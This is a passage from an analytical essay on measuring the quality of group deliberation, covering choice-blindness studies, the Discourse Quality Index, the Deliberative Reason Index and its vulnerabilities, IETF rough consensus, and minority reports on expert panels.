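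People corrected 48% of the reversals in the first experiment and 50% in the second. When they didn't correct a reversal, their own view moved towards the false answer. These are the average shifts in points, calculated from the researchers' combined estimates for both experiments:

| | Minutes later | A week later | Retention share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read out the false answer | 19.6 | 10.5 | 54% |
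| Also explained it | 30.3 | 20.2 | 67% |

A week later, 41% of these answers in the first experiment and 47% in the second were still on the opposite side of the midline from the person's original view.

People changed sides on 12% and 17% of the answers that the software had left alone. Someone answering by coin toss would change sides half the time, so coin-tossing could account for at most 24% to 34% of the answers. People accepted about half of the reversals, so some of them must have had a real view and still failed to notice that it had been reversed.

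If we count every reversal, corrected or not, people's views moved by 12 to 13 points within minutes. The AI systems in Hackenburg and colleagues' 2026 experiments moved people about as far by arguing with them. Here the experimenter offered no arguments, so any persuasion came from the participants themselves.

### When the question creates the durability

Explaining the answer made the initial shift larger, and a week later the remaining shift was nearly twice that of the other group. Both groups in the table lost about 10 points over the week, so explaining the answer did not slow the fading.

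This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the table leaves out the reversals that people corrected. Having to explain an answer gives people another chance to spot the switch, and those who had to explain did correct slightly more reversals (53% compared with 44% in the first experiment, and 56% compared with 46% in the second). The people who still accepted a reversal after explaining it may therefore have been easier to move to begin with. When Strandberg and colleagues included all the reversals, explaining added only about 3 points to the shift in each experiment, which could be due to chance. However, if the difference came from weaker views, people's initial confidence in an answer should have predicted how far it would move, and it hardly did. Giving reasons probably strengthens a view, but these experiments aren't enough to be sure.

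They also don't explain how it would work. People talked for a minute and a half on average, and those who talked longer about a false answer didn't move further. Strandberg and colleagues suggest that explaining a view to someone may act as a public commitment, much like signing a petition. Some people who corrected a reversal also seem to have been affected. The longer they spent on it, the more they moved towards the false answer, and the researchers noticed that they often began to argue for that answer before correcting it.

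An evaluator who asks for reasons and later retests the same people can't treat the two results as independent evidence. Suppose being asked for reasons keeps 10 more of Birch's supporters in favour a year later. Birch would then keep 16 of the 30 supporters the discussion added instead of 6, and a question in the evaluator's own survey would have raised its retention share from 20% to 53%. To measure this effect, the evaluator could ask a random half of the group for reasons before the retest and the other half only afterwards.

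### Who notices, and what the trick leaves open

People rarely receive false reports of their own opinions outside a laboratory, and believing one isn't foolish, since most of us trust a form we filled in ten minutes ago. Strandberg and colleagues point out that people's new ratings were about halfway between their original answer and the false one, as we would expect if they gave some weight to both.

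About half the reversals also failed. People were more likely to correct an answer if they had been confident about it and, in the second experiment, if they scored well on a short test of analytical thinking. In one of the test's puzzles, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs $1 more than the ball, and the test-taker has to find the price of the ball. The tempting answer is 10 cents, but the right one is 5. The researchers don't know whether high scorers remembered their answers better or had more consistent opinions. Political involvement made no detectable difference to whether people corrected their answers.

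*Correction of Manipulated Responses in the Choice Blindness Paradigm* studied 118 people, who corrected 58% of the reversals. It found that only the extremity of the original answer predicted correction, and that how much people enjoy hard thinking did not. This doesn't contradict the puzzle result, because someone can be good at puzzles without liking them.

A confabulated reason can also be a good one. A man who explains why the state should read his email has a reason for that policy, even though that reason played no part in his original rating. His explanation is evidence that he can defend the view, but we can't tell from it how he came to hold the view or whether he would have defended the opposite just as well.

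### Two ways to score an answer

Researchers can still use stated reasons to find out how well people understand a question. In *Argument Repertoire as a Reliable and Valid Measure of Opinion Quality*, Cappella, Price and Nir (2002) count the relevant reasons people can give for their own opinion and those they think opponents might have. According to the Deliberative Democracy Institute Wiki's *Argument repertoire*, a reason is relevant if public debate recognises it as plausible, so "I know some Republicans" doesn't count as a reason for supporting the party. Coders don't judge whether the reasons are accurate, consistent or backed by evidence.

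Argument repertoire partly avoids the problem of confabulation, because people don't claim that an opponent's reasons caused their own view. The participants in the park who argued fluently for a view they had just rejected would deserve some credit under this measure, since they evidently knew the other side's case.

Steenbergen, Bächtiger and colleagues (2003), in *Measuring Political Deliberation*, developed the Discourse Quality Index to score speeches in a debate. It is based on Habermas's account of how people ought to argue, and covers matters such as respect for counterarguments, appeals to the common good and attempts at compromise. One of its scales measures how completely a speaker justifies a demand:

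| Score | Justification | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No reason | "Close the high street." |
| 1 | A reason without a clear link to the demand | "Close it. We owe that to the town's character." |
| 2 | One complete justification | "Close it. Parents could relax without the traffic, so they would stay longer and spend more." |
| 3 | Two or more complete justifications | The same, plus "and the cafés could put tables in the road, so they would need more staff." |

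Suppose a supporter in Alder says: "Close it. Parents could relax without the traffic, so they would stay longer and spend more. We owe it to the town's character, too. But I do see the shopkeepers' point about Saturday deliveries." This answer earns 3 points for argument repertoire because it contains two reasons in favour (trade and character) and one against (deliveries). It scores 2 on the justification scale because the speaker explains how closing the street would help trade but not how it would help the town's character. Explaining the effect on character as well would raise the justification score to 3 without changing the repertoire score. Mentioning that some older people need to park nearby would add a point to the repertoire score only.

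Coders seem to find it easier to count reasons than to grade them. Two of the index's creators scored 56 speeches from a House of Commons debate, and their agreement on the justification scale was 0.62, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. In *Nudge for Deliberativeness* (2020), two coders counted the arguments in people's responses to a post about immigration, and their agreement was 0.79 for arguments against it and 0.84 for arguments in favour. The texts were very different, so this is only a rough comparison.

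The supporter in Alder could replace the point about parents with an invented statistic about sales in other towns without scoring lower on either measure. Steenbergen and colleagues acknowledge that their index doesn't cover the substance of arguments. They also left out sincerity because coders can't observe it, although Habermas considered it essential. Even a perfect test of sincerity wouldn't detect confabulation, because the speaker believes what they are saying. Neither measure tests whether a group's reasons fit its choices, so that requires a separate index.

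### Supplying the reasons

The easiest way to raise either score is to give people reasons. In *Search or Chat?* (2026), people used a chatbot or a search engine to read about a debated topic, then listed the arguments that were new to them. Chatbot users listed 2.77 on average after about three prompts, and search users listed 2.58, a difference that could easily be due to chance. About two thirds of the chatbot users (66.3%) did not change their attitude. A few minutes with a chatbot can therefore give a person nearly three new arguments without changing their opinion.

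Something similar can happen within a discussion. *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (2025) reports that participants expressed about 8% more distinct arguments when a bot that openly identified itself as an AI moderator joined. But they didn't regard the discussion as any more open to a wide range of viewpoints.

Some of this is education. People who learn the shopkeepers' actual objections understand the dispute better, whoever told them, and if they still support the closure, their support is better informed. It is therefore hard to raise scores for opponents' reasons without doing some good, provided that opponents would recognise those reasons. An evaluator could check this by having the shopkeepers mark the half of the answers that gives opponents' reasons. Cappella and colleagues found that people who took part in online deliberations tended to score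 higher on the issues they discussed, though people with high scores were also more likely to attend.

Supplying people with more reasons for what they already accept is less useful. It gives them something to say when the evaluator asks, and saying it may strengthen their commitment to the view. In Birch, repetition gave the leaflet away, but an AI mediator could write each of the 80 supporters a different justification with every link in place. The evaluator might then have to test whether the reason was supporting anything. If a woman says she favours the closure because families will spend more, the evaluator could show her good evidence that they won't and ask again. If she keeps her view and finds another reason, the first one probably wasn't doing much work. (She may also have had several reasons all along, so one such answer wouldn't prove much.)

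### A chatbot that asks questions

A system could instead help people work out their own reasons. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested a chatbot instructed to stay neutral and ask questions. It asked people what they thought, which parts they knew and which they were assuming, and how an opponent might reason. If they wanted facts, it told them to look the facts up themselves.

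The experiment had 1,173 American participants in 391 groups of three. Each group discussed one of three policies by text message: ending federal funding for public broadcasting, requiring people to work in order to receive Medicaid (public health insurance mainly for people on low incomes), or letting the police use live facial recognition. Beforehand, participants spent seven minutes either talking to the chatbot, answering similar questions in writing, or watching an irrelevant video. A language model scored each relevant message in the discussion on an adapted version of the Discourse Quality Index.

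Groups that used the chatbot scored 0.31 standard deviations higher than groups that watched the video, so about 62% of the chatbot groups did better than the median video group. They also scored 0.27 standard deviations higher than groups that answered the questions in writing. The written questions alone produced no detectable improvement over the video.

The gain is in how people argued, but the evidence that their reasons improved is weaker. On the justification scale alone, the chatbot groups did better than the groups with written questions, but their lead of 0.22 standard deviations over the video groups could be due to chance. Google's Gemma 4 was both the chatbot and the judge, so it may have encouraged a style of argument that it then scored highly. Li and colleagues compared its scores with those of another Google model and had people check 108 messages. These checks make a gross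 error unlikely but don't rule out a shared bias toward well-formed sentences.

The results on opinion change are more encouraging. Before the discussion began, 13.8% of the people who had talked to the chatbot switched between supporting, opposing and being neutral, compared with 7.4% of those who wrote and 6.4% of those who watched the video. This suggests that explaining a view doesn't always entrench it. The people who wrote had more extreme views afterwards than those who watched the video, and may have spent the seven minutes persuading themselves. Perhaps a conversation about what people don't know has a different effect from a request to defend what they have said. By the end of the discussion, all three groups had changed their opinions by about the same amount.

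Members of each group also moved closer together during the discussion. On a seven-point scale, the distance between the two most extreme members shrank by 0.56 points in the chatbot groups, 0.45 in the writing groups and 0.37 in the video groups. Li and colleagues don't report a test of whether these amounts differ, and didn't question the participants again. A better discussion may have led to a better agreement, but the experiment didn't measure the quality of the agreement.

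The chatbot made a difference only in groups whose members disagreed at the start. Where nobody disagreed, the discourse scores were about the same in all three conditions, and they were lower overall. An evaluator who ranked agreements by these scores would therefore rank some groups lower because their members had little to disagree about.

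## The Deliberative Reason Index: whether a group's reasons fit its choices

The Deliberative Reason Index (DRI) compares what people think about an issue with what they want done about it, whereas argument repertoire and the Discourse Quality Index score what people say. In *How Deliberation Happens*, Niemeyer, Veri and colleagues (2023) used the DRI to find out whether 19 forums had helped their participants reason together.

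Participants fill in the same private survey before and after a forum. They rate their agreement with 20 to 40 considerations, which are statements of value, belief or experience that researchers take from public debate. They also rank a short list of policy options. At a citizens' jury in Queensland in 2000, for example, 12 people spent four days discussing the Bloomfield Track, a rough road through the Daintree rainforest. One consideration was that erosion from the track was damaging coral reefs, and another was that the track gave quick access to remote areas. The five options ranged from closing the road to laying bitumen on it.

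### From two correlations to a score

For each pair of participants, researchers calculate one correlation between their ratings of the considerations and another between their rankings of the options. Both run from 1 (the same order) to −1 (the reverse order). In the Queensland rankings printed in *The Ends of Deliberation* (Niemeyer and Dryzek, 2007), one participant ranked closing the road first and leaving it alone second after the jury. Another ranked those two in the opposite order and the rest identically, which gives a correlation of 0.9.

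Intersubjective consistency is how closely a pair's two correlations match. On a graph with agreement on considerations (*c*) along the bottom and agreement on options (*p*) up the side, a perfectly consistent pair lies on the diagonal line where the two are equal. The distance of any other pair from that line is

distance = |c − p| / √2

Flechtner (2026), in *The Deliberative Deficit*, gives this formula for the whole group:

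index = 1 − 2 × (average of |c − p| over all pairs)

A group of *n* people has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so the 12 jurors made 66. Here are three invented pairs, each with the score that a group would get if all its pairs were like that one:

| Pair | *c* | *p* | Distance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dan and Ella | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.07 | 0.8 |
| Femi and Grace | −0.2 | 0.9 | 0.78 | −1.2 |
| Hugh and Ines | −0.7 | −0.6 | 0.07 | 0.8 |

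Femi and Grace want almost the same thing but see the issue differently. Hugh and Ines want nearly opposite things, and their views of the issue are just as far apart, so they score as well as Dan and Ella.

Flechtner gives the range of the index as −1 to 1, but Femi and Grace show that a single pair could in theory score −3. Niemeyer and colleagues note that in practice most groups score between 0 and 1.

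Random answers would score above 0 on average. With 30 considerations and five options, the formula would give about 0.1. With ten options it would give about 0.4, because correlations between longer random rankings tend to be closer to 0. Comparing a group's scores on the same survey before and after a forum is therefore safer than comparing groups that answered different surveys. *Package ‘deliberr’* (Kreia Umbelino and Veri, 2026), a manual for free software that calculates the index, describes a test of whether a group's score could be due to chance. The software offers an original and an adjusted version of the formula, so anyone comparing published scores has to check which version produced them.

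### High scores without agreement

Suppose that two groups of four people discuss closing the high street:

| | Split group | Unanimous group |
|---|---|---|
| Want the closure | 2 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Pairs on the same side | 2 pairs, *c* = 0.8, *p* = 0.8 | 6 pairs, *c* = 0.1, *p* = 0.9 |
| Pairs on opposite sides | 4 pairs, *c* = −0.6, *p* = −0.5 | none |
| Index | 0.87 | −0.60 |

The unanimous group scores higher on endorsement rate but far lower on the index, because its members want the same thing while seeing the issue differently. Walter's compromise on Ukraine would probably have scored badly too, since people reached it through opposite arguments about the cost of aid.

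The index's creators prefer the split group because they don't think deliberation has to end in consensus. They look for meta-consensus, which is agreement about the nature of an issue but not necessarily about what to do. Niemeyer and Dryzek describe three forms. People can accept one another's values as legitimate while ranking them differently, accept a disputed belief as credible without sharing it, or agree on which options are worth considering. With this shared understanding, a shopkeeper who opposes the closure can see why a parent worried about traffic would want it.

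We would expect a group like that to score high, but the score is indirect evidence because the survey doesn't measure whether people regard their opponents' values as legitimate. Two hostile camps that had never spoken to each other could also score 0.87 if each had a consistent set of beliefs that fit its preferred option.

### What changed in Queensland

Seven of the 12 participants ranked closing the road last before the jury, and seven ranked it first afterwards. The index rose from −0.07 to 0.49, which means the average gap between a pair's two correlations fell from about 0.54 to about 0.26.

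Niemeyer and Dryzek attribute the low initial score to the public campaigns. Environmentalists had stressed damage to the reef, and the road's supporters had stressed access for isolated communities. Before the jury, participants tended to accept both claims, but by the end they rejected both. They came to see an existing inland road as another way to provide access, and worried more about the development a better road would bring to the rainforest.

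The jurors' views of the issue were fairly similar from the start. The average correlation between two people's considerations rose only from 0.45 to 0.52, while the average for their options rose from 0.13 to 0.72. According to Niemeyer and Dryzek, the campaigns had kept people from seeing what their own values implied, and four days of discussion corrected this.

Many jurors may instead have begun with no real view, as Converse would have suspected, and formed one during the event. To check this, Niemeyer and Dryzek divided the jurors into those who mainly wanted to preserve the rainforest and everyone else. Before the jury, pairs from the same group who agreed more on considerations also tended to agree more on options, but only weakly (correlations of 0.18 and 0.26). In mixed pairs, the correlation was negative (−0.27). This suggests that the jurors' views had some structure but not a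 shared one, though with only 12 jurors the evidence is weak.

Queensland is an awkward example for an index meant to be independent of consensus, because the jurors also came much closer to agreeing on what to do.

### Nineteen forums

The index rose in 16 of the 19 forums. Seventeen of the forums consisted of randomly selected citizens, and two consisted of people with a stake in the issue. Niemeyer and colleagues estimate that taking part raised the index by 0.113 on average, which they call substantial because most scores lie between 0 and 1. This average increase is about a fifth of the rise in Queensland. Their analysis covers 387 of the 722 people who deliberated, so the estimate could be too high if those 387 were unusually engaged.

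A study in Uppsala, Sweden, provides better evidence that deliberation caused the increase. Scores improved in both groups that deliberated, but not in a control group that answered the survey at the same two times without deliberating.

The Uppsala group that improved more had spent more time on group building, meaning early activities that prepare people to work together. Niemeyer and colleagues rated every forum's group building on a five-level scale. At level 3, the most common, organisers tell participants the rules for discussion. At level 4, participants draw up their own rules, and at level 5 they also receive training in techniques such as mindfulness. Each extra level was associated with an increase of 0.076 in the index, about two thirds of the effect of deliberation itself. Longer forums did no better than shorter ones, and participants' age, gender and education made little difference.

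The researchers scored each issue's complexity from 1 to 4, according to how broad the question was, how technical it was and how large an area it concerned. Complexity had no clear effect on its own, but in forums with little group building, the index improved less when the issue was complex. This disadvantage disappeared at the highest levels of group building.

On simple issues, forums with more expected influence on policy tended to score higher. On the most complex issues they tended to score lower, although the differences were significant only between forums with the most and the least influence. Niemeyer and colleagues suspect that people who could influence policy start to bargain instead of reasoning. At one forum on climate change, the firmest sceptics behaved strategically while decision-makers were in the room and left once they realised that they would not prevail. The group's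 score improved after the sceptics left.

These comparisons between forums are weaker evidence than the Uppsala control group. Forums that differed in group building also differed in topic, country and organiser, and only one forum used level 5.

Flechtner reports a similar average rise in later data, 0.099 across 12 citizens' assemblies with 407 participants, with a plausible range of 0.026 to 0.196. Some of these assemblies are probably among the original 19, so this is only partly new evidence. Researchers have also used the method outside forums. *Intersubjective reasoning in political deliberation (2019)* compares the reasoning of climate sceptics and non-sceptics, and Flechtner applies the index to groups of language models.

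Flechtner suggests also using the index on the Habermas Machine, to find out whether participants have taken in one another's reasons or merely accepted the wording. The test would be easy to add to the questions already asked before and after each session.

### Pressure to conform

Niemeyer and colleagues argue that social pressure can't easily explain the increases in the index. If people merely went along with the group's preferred option, they would agree more about options without agreeing more about considerations, and the index should fall.

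That is true only when people already agree about options at least as much as about considerations. In many of the forums, they began with less agreement about options, as the Queensland jurors did. Consider a pair whose agreement matches the jury's initial averages, 0.45 for considerations and 0.13 for options. Their score is 0.36. If a domineering juror pushes their agreement on options up to 0.45 without changing their views of the issue, their score rises to 1. Pressure would lower the score only after agreement on options had passed 0.45.

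The researchers have two better replies. Participants filled in the survey privately, as in a deliberative poll. In the forums whose results the researchers plotted, pairs who still disagreed about both considerations and options also moved closer to the diagonal, which pressure to agree would not explain.

### Different reasons for the same choice

A deeper objection is that there may be nothing wrong with Femi and Grace. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein introduced the term "incompletely theorized agreement" for cases where people agree on what to do without agreeing on why. Judges with opposing philosophies of law can still decide a case the same way, and a town can build a hospital without settling whether health is a right. Even people in Rawls's overlapping consensus could score poorly if the survey covered their religious and philosophical outlooks, though they might score well if it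 covered the political principles they share.

Niemeyer and Dryzek accept that their ideal, in its purest form, excludes incompletely theorized agreements. They reply that such agreements can work but are easily upset when the facts or the framing of an issue change. In their Queensland example, people with two different viewpoints wanted a road to stay open before the jury began. Some put the community first and doubted that the road did much good or harm. Others put the environment first and thought that the road damaged the reef but also helped the community, so upgrading it might solve both problems. By the end of the jury, the second viewpoint had all but disappeared, and so had the agreement to keep the road open.

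Agreement may be sturdier when people have different reasons for it. If all 80 of Alder's supporters want the closure for trade, a report that trade will suffer threatens all 80 votes, but it threatens only 40 if the other 40 supporters want cleaner air. One failed truce doesn't show that such agreements are fragile in general. Researchers could test which kind lasts better by giving such news to groups with high and low scores and asking them again later.

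Niemeyer and Dryzek also allow that people may assent to a collective decision for different reasons, including fear of what would happen without a decision. Their ideal applies to the views people bring to the decision. A low score is therefore a reason to ask why people accepted an agreement, and their reasons may be respectable.

A high score also does not guarantee that the group can explain its decision. Suppose Asha, Ben and Carol all think that the street should close only if closure would help trade and deliveries could continue. Asha believes both, Ben believes only the part about trade, and Carol only the part about deliveries. Majorities believe each part, but a majority votes against closing the street. Each person is consistent and all three apply the same rule, but the group has no consistent reason for its decision. In *Collectivizing Public Reason*, Moen considers several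 solutions and favours deliberation, partly because it gives people an incentive to share what they know.

### The list of considerations

The score depends on which considerations the researchers list. If someone opposes the closure because his wife needs to park near the chemist, and the survey doesn't mention parking, his choice will look unrelated to his reasons. Flechtner (2025), in *Automatic generation of DRI Statements*, warns that such gaps can produce changes in agreement on options that the listed considerations don't explain.

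Adding the missing statement may not be enough, because the formula cannot give extra weight to the consideration that matters most to a person. Suppose two people rank 30 considerations in the same order, except that one puts parking first and the other puts it last. Their rankings still have a correlation of about 0.81. If parking decides the choice for both people and they rank the options in opposite orders, their score is about −2.6, even though each has chosen what their reasons support.

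Researchers usually compile the list from interviews and media coverage, which takes a great deal of work. For the Bloomfield Track they also drew on parliamentary reports. Flechtner's thesis automates much of this with language models:

1. The researcher collects news articles on the issue and divides it into subtopics.
2. A program compares the meaning of the articles with that of sample statements for each subtopic.
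3. A language model reads the most relevant articles and writes considerations and policy options.
4. People assess the results and select the final statements.

He developed the method for a Swiss citizens' assembly on health costs, whose 100 members met between November 2024 and March 2025. To validate it, he also generated statements on food policy and compared them with a survey people had written for an earlier Swiss assembly.

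A program can cover far more articles than a researcher could read, so it may pick up arguments that a few interviews would miss. But journalists decide what goes into the articles. The man who needs to park near the chemist might mention it in an interview and never appear in a newspaper. Researchers could fill some of these gaps by asking participants, before the first survey, what the list had left out.

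### Padding the list and briefing the group

Whoever writes the list of considerations can raise the score by padding the list. Suppose Femi and Grace's correlation of −0.2 comes from ten contested statements, and the writer adds ten platitudes that both accept and ten absurdities that both reject. If they give identical answers to the new statements, and those answers vary about as much as their answers to the old ones, their correlation on considerations rises to about 0.6. Their score rises from −1.2 to 0.4, although neither has learned anything about the other. Padding can also be accidental. The Queensland list included "The fate of the Bloomfield Track is of no concern to me", which few people who had given up four days to discuss the track would accept.

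Comparing scores before and after a forum doesn't remove the problem. With a padded list, people seem to agree about considerations from the start, so anything that brings their choices together will close the gap between agreement on considerations and agreement on options. A system that optimised for endorsement could then raise the index as a by-product. To reveal this, evaluators should publish the average for each kind of agreement alongside the index. In Queensland, those averages show that most of the change was in the jurors' choices.

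A mediator that doesn't control the list could still brief the group. It could give everyone a chart showing which option to choose based on what they value most, with trade matched to closing the street and deliveries matched to keeping it open. Participants who followed the chart would become more consistent without having to agree. This is useful education if the chart is accurate, but the index could rise just as much if closure would actually ruin trade, because the formula doesn't account for whether a consideration is true or whether an option would have the expected effect.

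Niemeyer and colleagues recognise that participants might unconsciously adopt an expert's framework. They think this is unlikely when a forum hears from several sides, and they found no sign that it had driven their results. That defence is weaker for an AI mediator that briefs every participant alone, because nobody else would be there to offer a rival framework.

People might also become more consistent by picking an option and then adjusting their considerations to justify it, instead of bringing their choices into line with their considerations as hoped. The Swedes who defended answers they had never given show how readily this can happen. The index gives the same score in both cases. An evaluator could get some idea of which happened by also surveying people partway through the forum, to see whether their considerations or their choices changed first.

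The climate sceptics' departure suggests an even easier way to raise the score, which is to lose the people who don't fit. An organiser could make the sessions tedious for them or not follow up on their second survey. The remaining participants' score would rise without any of them changing their mind. Evaluators can limit this by calculating both scores only from people who answered both surveys, but they would still need to find those who left and ask them why.

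## Rough consensus at the IETF: what dissent says about an agreement

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), a volunteer body that sets technical standards for the internet, requires a working group to address a technical objection even if the person who raised it has given up or disappeared. The rule is meant to stop groups from reaching agreement simply because their opponents have stopped objecting.

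*On Consensus and Humming in the IETF* (Resnick, 2014; RFC 7282) explains that the IETF aims for "rough consensus", which means that a group must address every objection but need not accommodate it. For example, an objector might prefer protocol Y to protocol X because Y is simpler and more elegant. The others agree that it is, but they already have a lot of code similar to X and think that an untested protocol is riskier. They have addressed the objection, so they can go ahead with X even if the objector is still unhappy.

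If the chair asks "Is everyone OK with choice A?", everyone who would have liked something else will object. If the chair instead asks whether anyone can't live with A, the objections come mostly from people who think A won't work, and the chair can then ask them why. An endorsement rate doesn't distinguish people who prefer something else from people who believe the proposal will fail.

Resnick also warns against two ways of getting agreement. A minority that still sees a serious problem may tire of arguing and say, "Forget it, do what you want". Or two people may each drop a sound objection to the other's proposal so that both can go through. A survey would find less dissent afterwards in either case, but the first would leave one unsolved problem in the design and the second would leave two.

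### Humming instead of voting

The IETF has participants but no members, so nobody could say who would be entitled to vote. At meetings, a chair who wants a sense of the room may ask the supporters of each option to hum. Groups are supposed to make their final decisions on a mailing list, so humming can't settle them.

The hum is meant to show where the discussion should start. If a few people hum loudly for A and more people hum half-heartedly for B, the chair may start with A. The loud hummers may have seen a serious problem with B, while B's lukewarm supporters may have no technical objection to A. When the hums are about equal, any starting point will do, and some groups have tossed a coin to choose one.

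Humming has the same faults as a poll when it is used to measure support. Some people are louder than others, some "hum along with the crowd", and more people hum in favour if the chair asks who supports a proposal before asking about its drawbacks. Someone with an important concern may also keep quiet after hearing how many others want to go ahead. Resnick recommends that a chair who already senses agreement skip the hum and ask for objections.

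### A hundred to five

In one of Resnick's examples, a group of over 100 active participants broadly supports a new protocol, but a few object that it will congest the network and cannot slow down when that happens. Nobody replies. The chair then asks for final comments, and 100 people write that the document is ready. With five objectors, the endorsement rate is about 95%, but there is no rough consensus because the group has ignored the objection.

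In another example, half a dozen experts are designing a protocol. One of them wants to use an elegant new algorithm that works especially well on that expert's hardware. The others answer that the existing algorithm is well understood, widely used and good enough, even on that hardware. The proposer then recruits 100 people, mostly colleagues who have never taken part, to post messages in favour of the new algorithm. The chair asks each of them for new information, and none replies. The chair can then declare rough consensus for the existing algorithm, with five people for it and 100 against.

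Resnick admits that this is the most controversial part of the document. The example also makes his case easier to argue, because some of the recruits work in sales and have nothing to add. He would apply the same principle to experienced developers who repeat an argument that the group has answered. The chair's decision would then be harder, and it should be, because 100 experienced developers who are unconvinced by an answer are some evidence that the answer is poor.

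The rule therefore gives the chair a lot of power, in an organisation whose motto rejects "kings, presidents and voting". Resnick gives two safeguards. The chair should state which objection the group has answered, so that people can point out a misunderstanding, and anyone can appeal.

Resnick concedes that many IETF practices don't fit these principles, and the document is advisory. Under an older IETF procedure, 51% support isn't rough consensus and 99% is better than rough, which makes rough consensus sound like a percentage. A reviewer complained in *Review of: draft-resnick-on-consensus-05* (2013) that the draft offered "fundamental enhancements" to existing practice instead of clarifying it. Resnick says that in the IETF's experience, voting has led to worse technical results, but doesn't compare standards produced by voting with those produced by rough consensus.

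### Asking the losing side

A group could ask the objectors, rather than the chair, whether it has dealt with their case. In *Should We Aim for Consensus?*, Beatty and Moore (2010) argue that a lack of unanimity is no reason to doubt a group of scientists. They say a conclusion gets its authority from the quality of the deliberation behind it, and that a minority the others can't dismiss improves that quality.

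They recommend "deliberative acceptance", which builds on the philosopher Margaret Gilbert's idea that people can jointly accept a view as their group's view without each of them believing it. Members who still disagree let the conclusion stand because they accept that the group heard their case properly. Their judgment of the process is credible because they have the least reason to praise it. If Alder's 20 opponents say the discussion about the high street was fair, an outsider learns more than from the same statement by the 80 people who got what they wanted.

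But people who lose an argument often find it hard to judge whether they were heard separately from whether they won. The engineer with the elegant algorithm would probably never agree that the group had listened. If the agreement required that engineer's approval, one stubborn person could block it, which rough consensus is supposed to prevent.

Dissenters can also be too easily satisfied. A courteous chair might convince the five engineers that they had received a fair hearing, but the network would still become congested. Those still dissenting at the end also aren't typical of the original minority, because anyone persuaded by a good answer has left it. Evaluators should therefore put the question to everyone who started in the minority.

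Another objection is that publishing dissent may mislead outsiders. Dang (2023) cites evidence in *Minority Reports* that even modest disagreement among scientists reduces public support for environmental policies. Nash points out in *On the Political Costs of Scientific Dissent* that some public statements about science leave many non-experts with false beliefs. These are reasons for a group to present its dissent carefully, but they don't make the dissent less useful to someone judging the agreement.

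### Two dissenters on mammography

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) let its expert panels publish minority reports. Between 1977 and 2013 its consensus programme produced more than 160 statements on disputed medical questions, and Dang found that only three of them included a minority report. This is surprisingly few, because controversy was a main reason for calling a conference. NIH chose panellists who weren't advocates for either side, which may have helped them agree. They also had to produce a draft by the end of a three-day conference, and the deadline may have put pressure on them to agree.

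One of the three is NIH's *Breast Cancer Screening for Women Ages 40–49* (1997). The panel's 12 members heard from 32 experts in front of an audience of 1,100. Ten members concluded that the data didn't justify recommending mammograms for all women in their forties, and that each woman should decide for herself. The other two, Daniel Sullivan and Ruthann Zern, would have recommended screening for the whole age group.

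The two sides relied on the same eight trials and reported almost the same effect. The majority put the reduction in breast cancer deaths at 16% after about ten years, with a plausible range of 2% to 28%. They warned that some of the benefit might come from mammograms the women had after turning 50. The minority put the reduction at 17%, called it statistically significant and argued that flaws in the trials had probably made it look too small.

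They also disagreed about what counts as harm. Screening often finds small cancers confined to the milk ducts, some of which would never spread. The majority listed finding them as a risk because it could lead to unnecessary treatment, while the minority listed it as a benefit because nobody can tell which ones will spread. Yet all 12 agreed that women should get full information and that insurers should pay for mammograms for those who wanted them. The dissent rate of 17% leaves out these details, which could be useful to a doctor with a 45-year-old patient.

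All 12 panellists agreed at the end of the conference, but two dissented over the following weeks. CancerNetwork's *NIH Consensus Development Statement Sparks Rancor* describes passionate criticism from cancer specialists at the conference, where the director of the National Cancer Institute, Richard Klausner, publicly disagreed with the panel. *Mammography Screening for Women Ages 40-49* (Klausner, 1997) records his testimony on the subject before a Senate subcommittee two weeks later. The two dissenters may have set aside their doubts to meet the deadline, changed their minds on reflection or given in to outside pressure. NIH doesn't explain which. The dissent rate rose from zero to 17% within weeks, so a group that reports unanimity should ask its members again after the meeting.

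Panels that have to agree on one text sometimes leave out what they can't agree on. Dang's example is the UN's Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. For its fourth major report, the scientists couldn't agree on how much melting polar ice sheets would add to sea levels, so they left that contribution out, and their projection turned out to be well below later observations. Dang would rather have a majority report and a minority report, to show readers where the evidence is open to dispute and to make the majority argue more carefully.

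Critics worry that this would split groups and give fringe views a platform. The Many Smiles Collaboration, which studied whether smiling makes people happier, is some evidence against the first worry. Its 21 laboratories included supporters and critics of the theory, and it promised from the start to publish any dissent alongside the main paper. Nobody needed to write one, because the remaining disagreements fitted into the main text. Members reported that the promise had made them more confident about taking part. Because they could easily have dissented openly, their silence is better evidence of agreement than the silence of a panel that made no such promise.

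### When everyone agrees

In *Too good to be true* (2016), Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues show how unanimous evidence can weaken a case. In one example, witnesses try to identify a criminal in a police line-up. Based on earlier experiments, Gunn and colleagues assume that a witness picks the suspect 52% of the time if the suspect is guilty and 13% of the time if not. They also assume that 1% of line-ups are biased, for example because the suspect looks different from everyone else, and that witnesses then pick the suspect 90% of the time regardless of guilt. The first three matching identifications make guilt more likely, but each further one makes it less likely because continued agreement increasingly suggests that the line-up is biased.

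The same reasoning applies to a group's votes. Let *r* be the chance, before anyone votes, that someone has rigged the process so that everybody agrees. Let *a* be the chance that each person agrees when the process is sound. If all *n* people agree, then

chance of rigging = r / (r + (1 − r) × aⁿ)

Suppose *r* is 1% and *a* is 90%. Ten people in a sound process would all agree about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰), so the chance of rigging after ten unanimous votes is 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.35), or 2.8%. Larger groups look more suspicious:

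| Unanimous votes | Chance of rigging |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1% |
| 10 | 2.8% |
| 20 | 7.7% |
| 50 | 66% |

A process can be rigged without fraud, for example if nobody dares to contradict the chairman or if an AI mediator gives everyone the same one-sided briefing. The votes are then no longer evidence for the conclusion, though it may still be true.

The formula assumes that votes in a sound process are independent, meaning that one person's vote doesn't help predict another's. This is rarely true of people who have heard the same evidence and discussed it, and the result depends heavily on this assumption. Suppose that half of all questions are easy, with each person agreeing 99% of the time, and half are hard, with each agreeing 81% of the time. The average is still 90%, but a sound group of 50 would now be unanimous about 30% of the time, nearly always on an easy question. Unanimity on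 an easy question is not suspicious, so the chance of rigging after 50 unanimous votes falls from 66% to about 3%.

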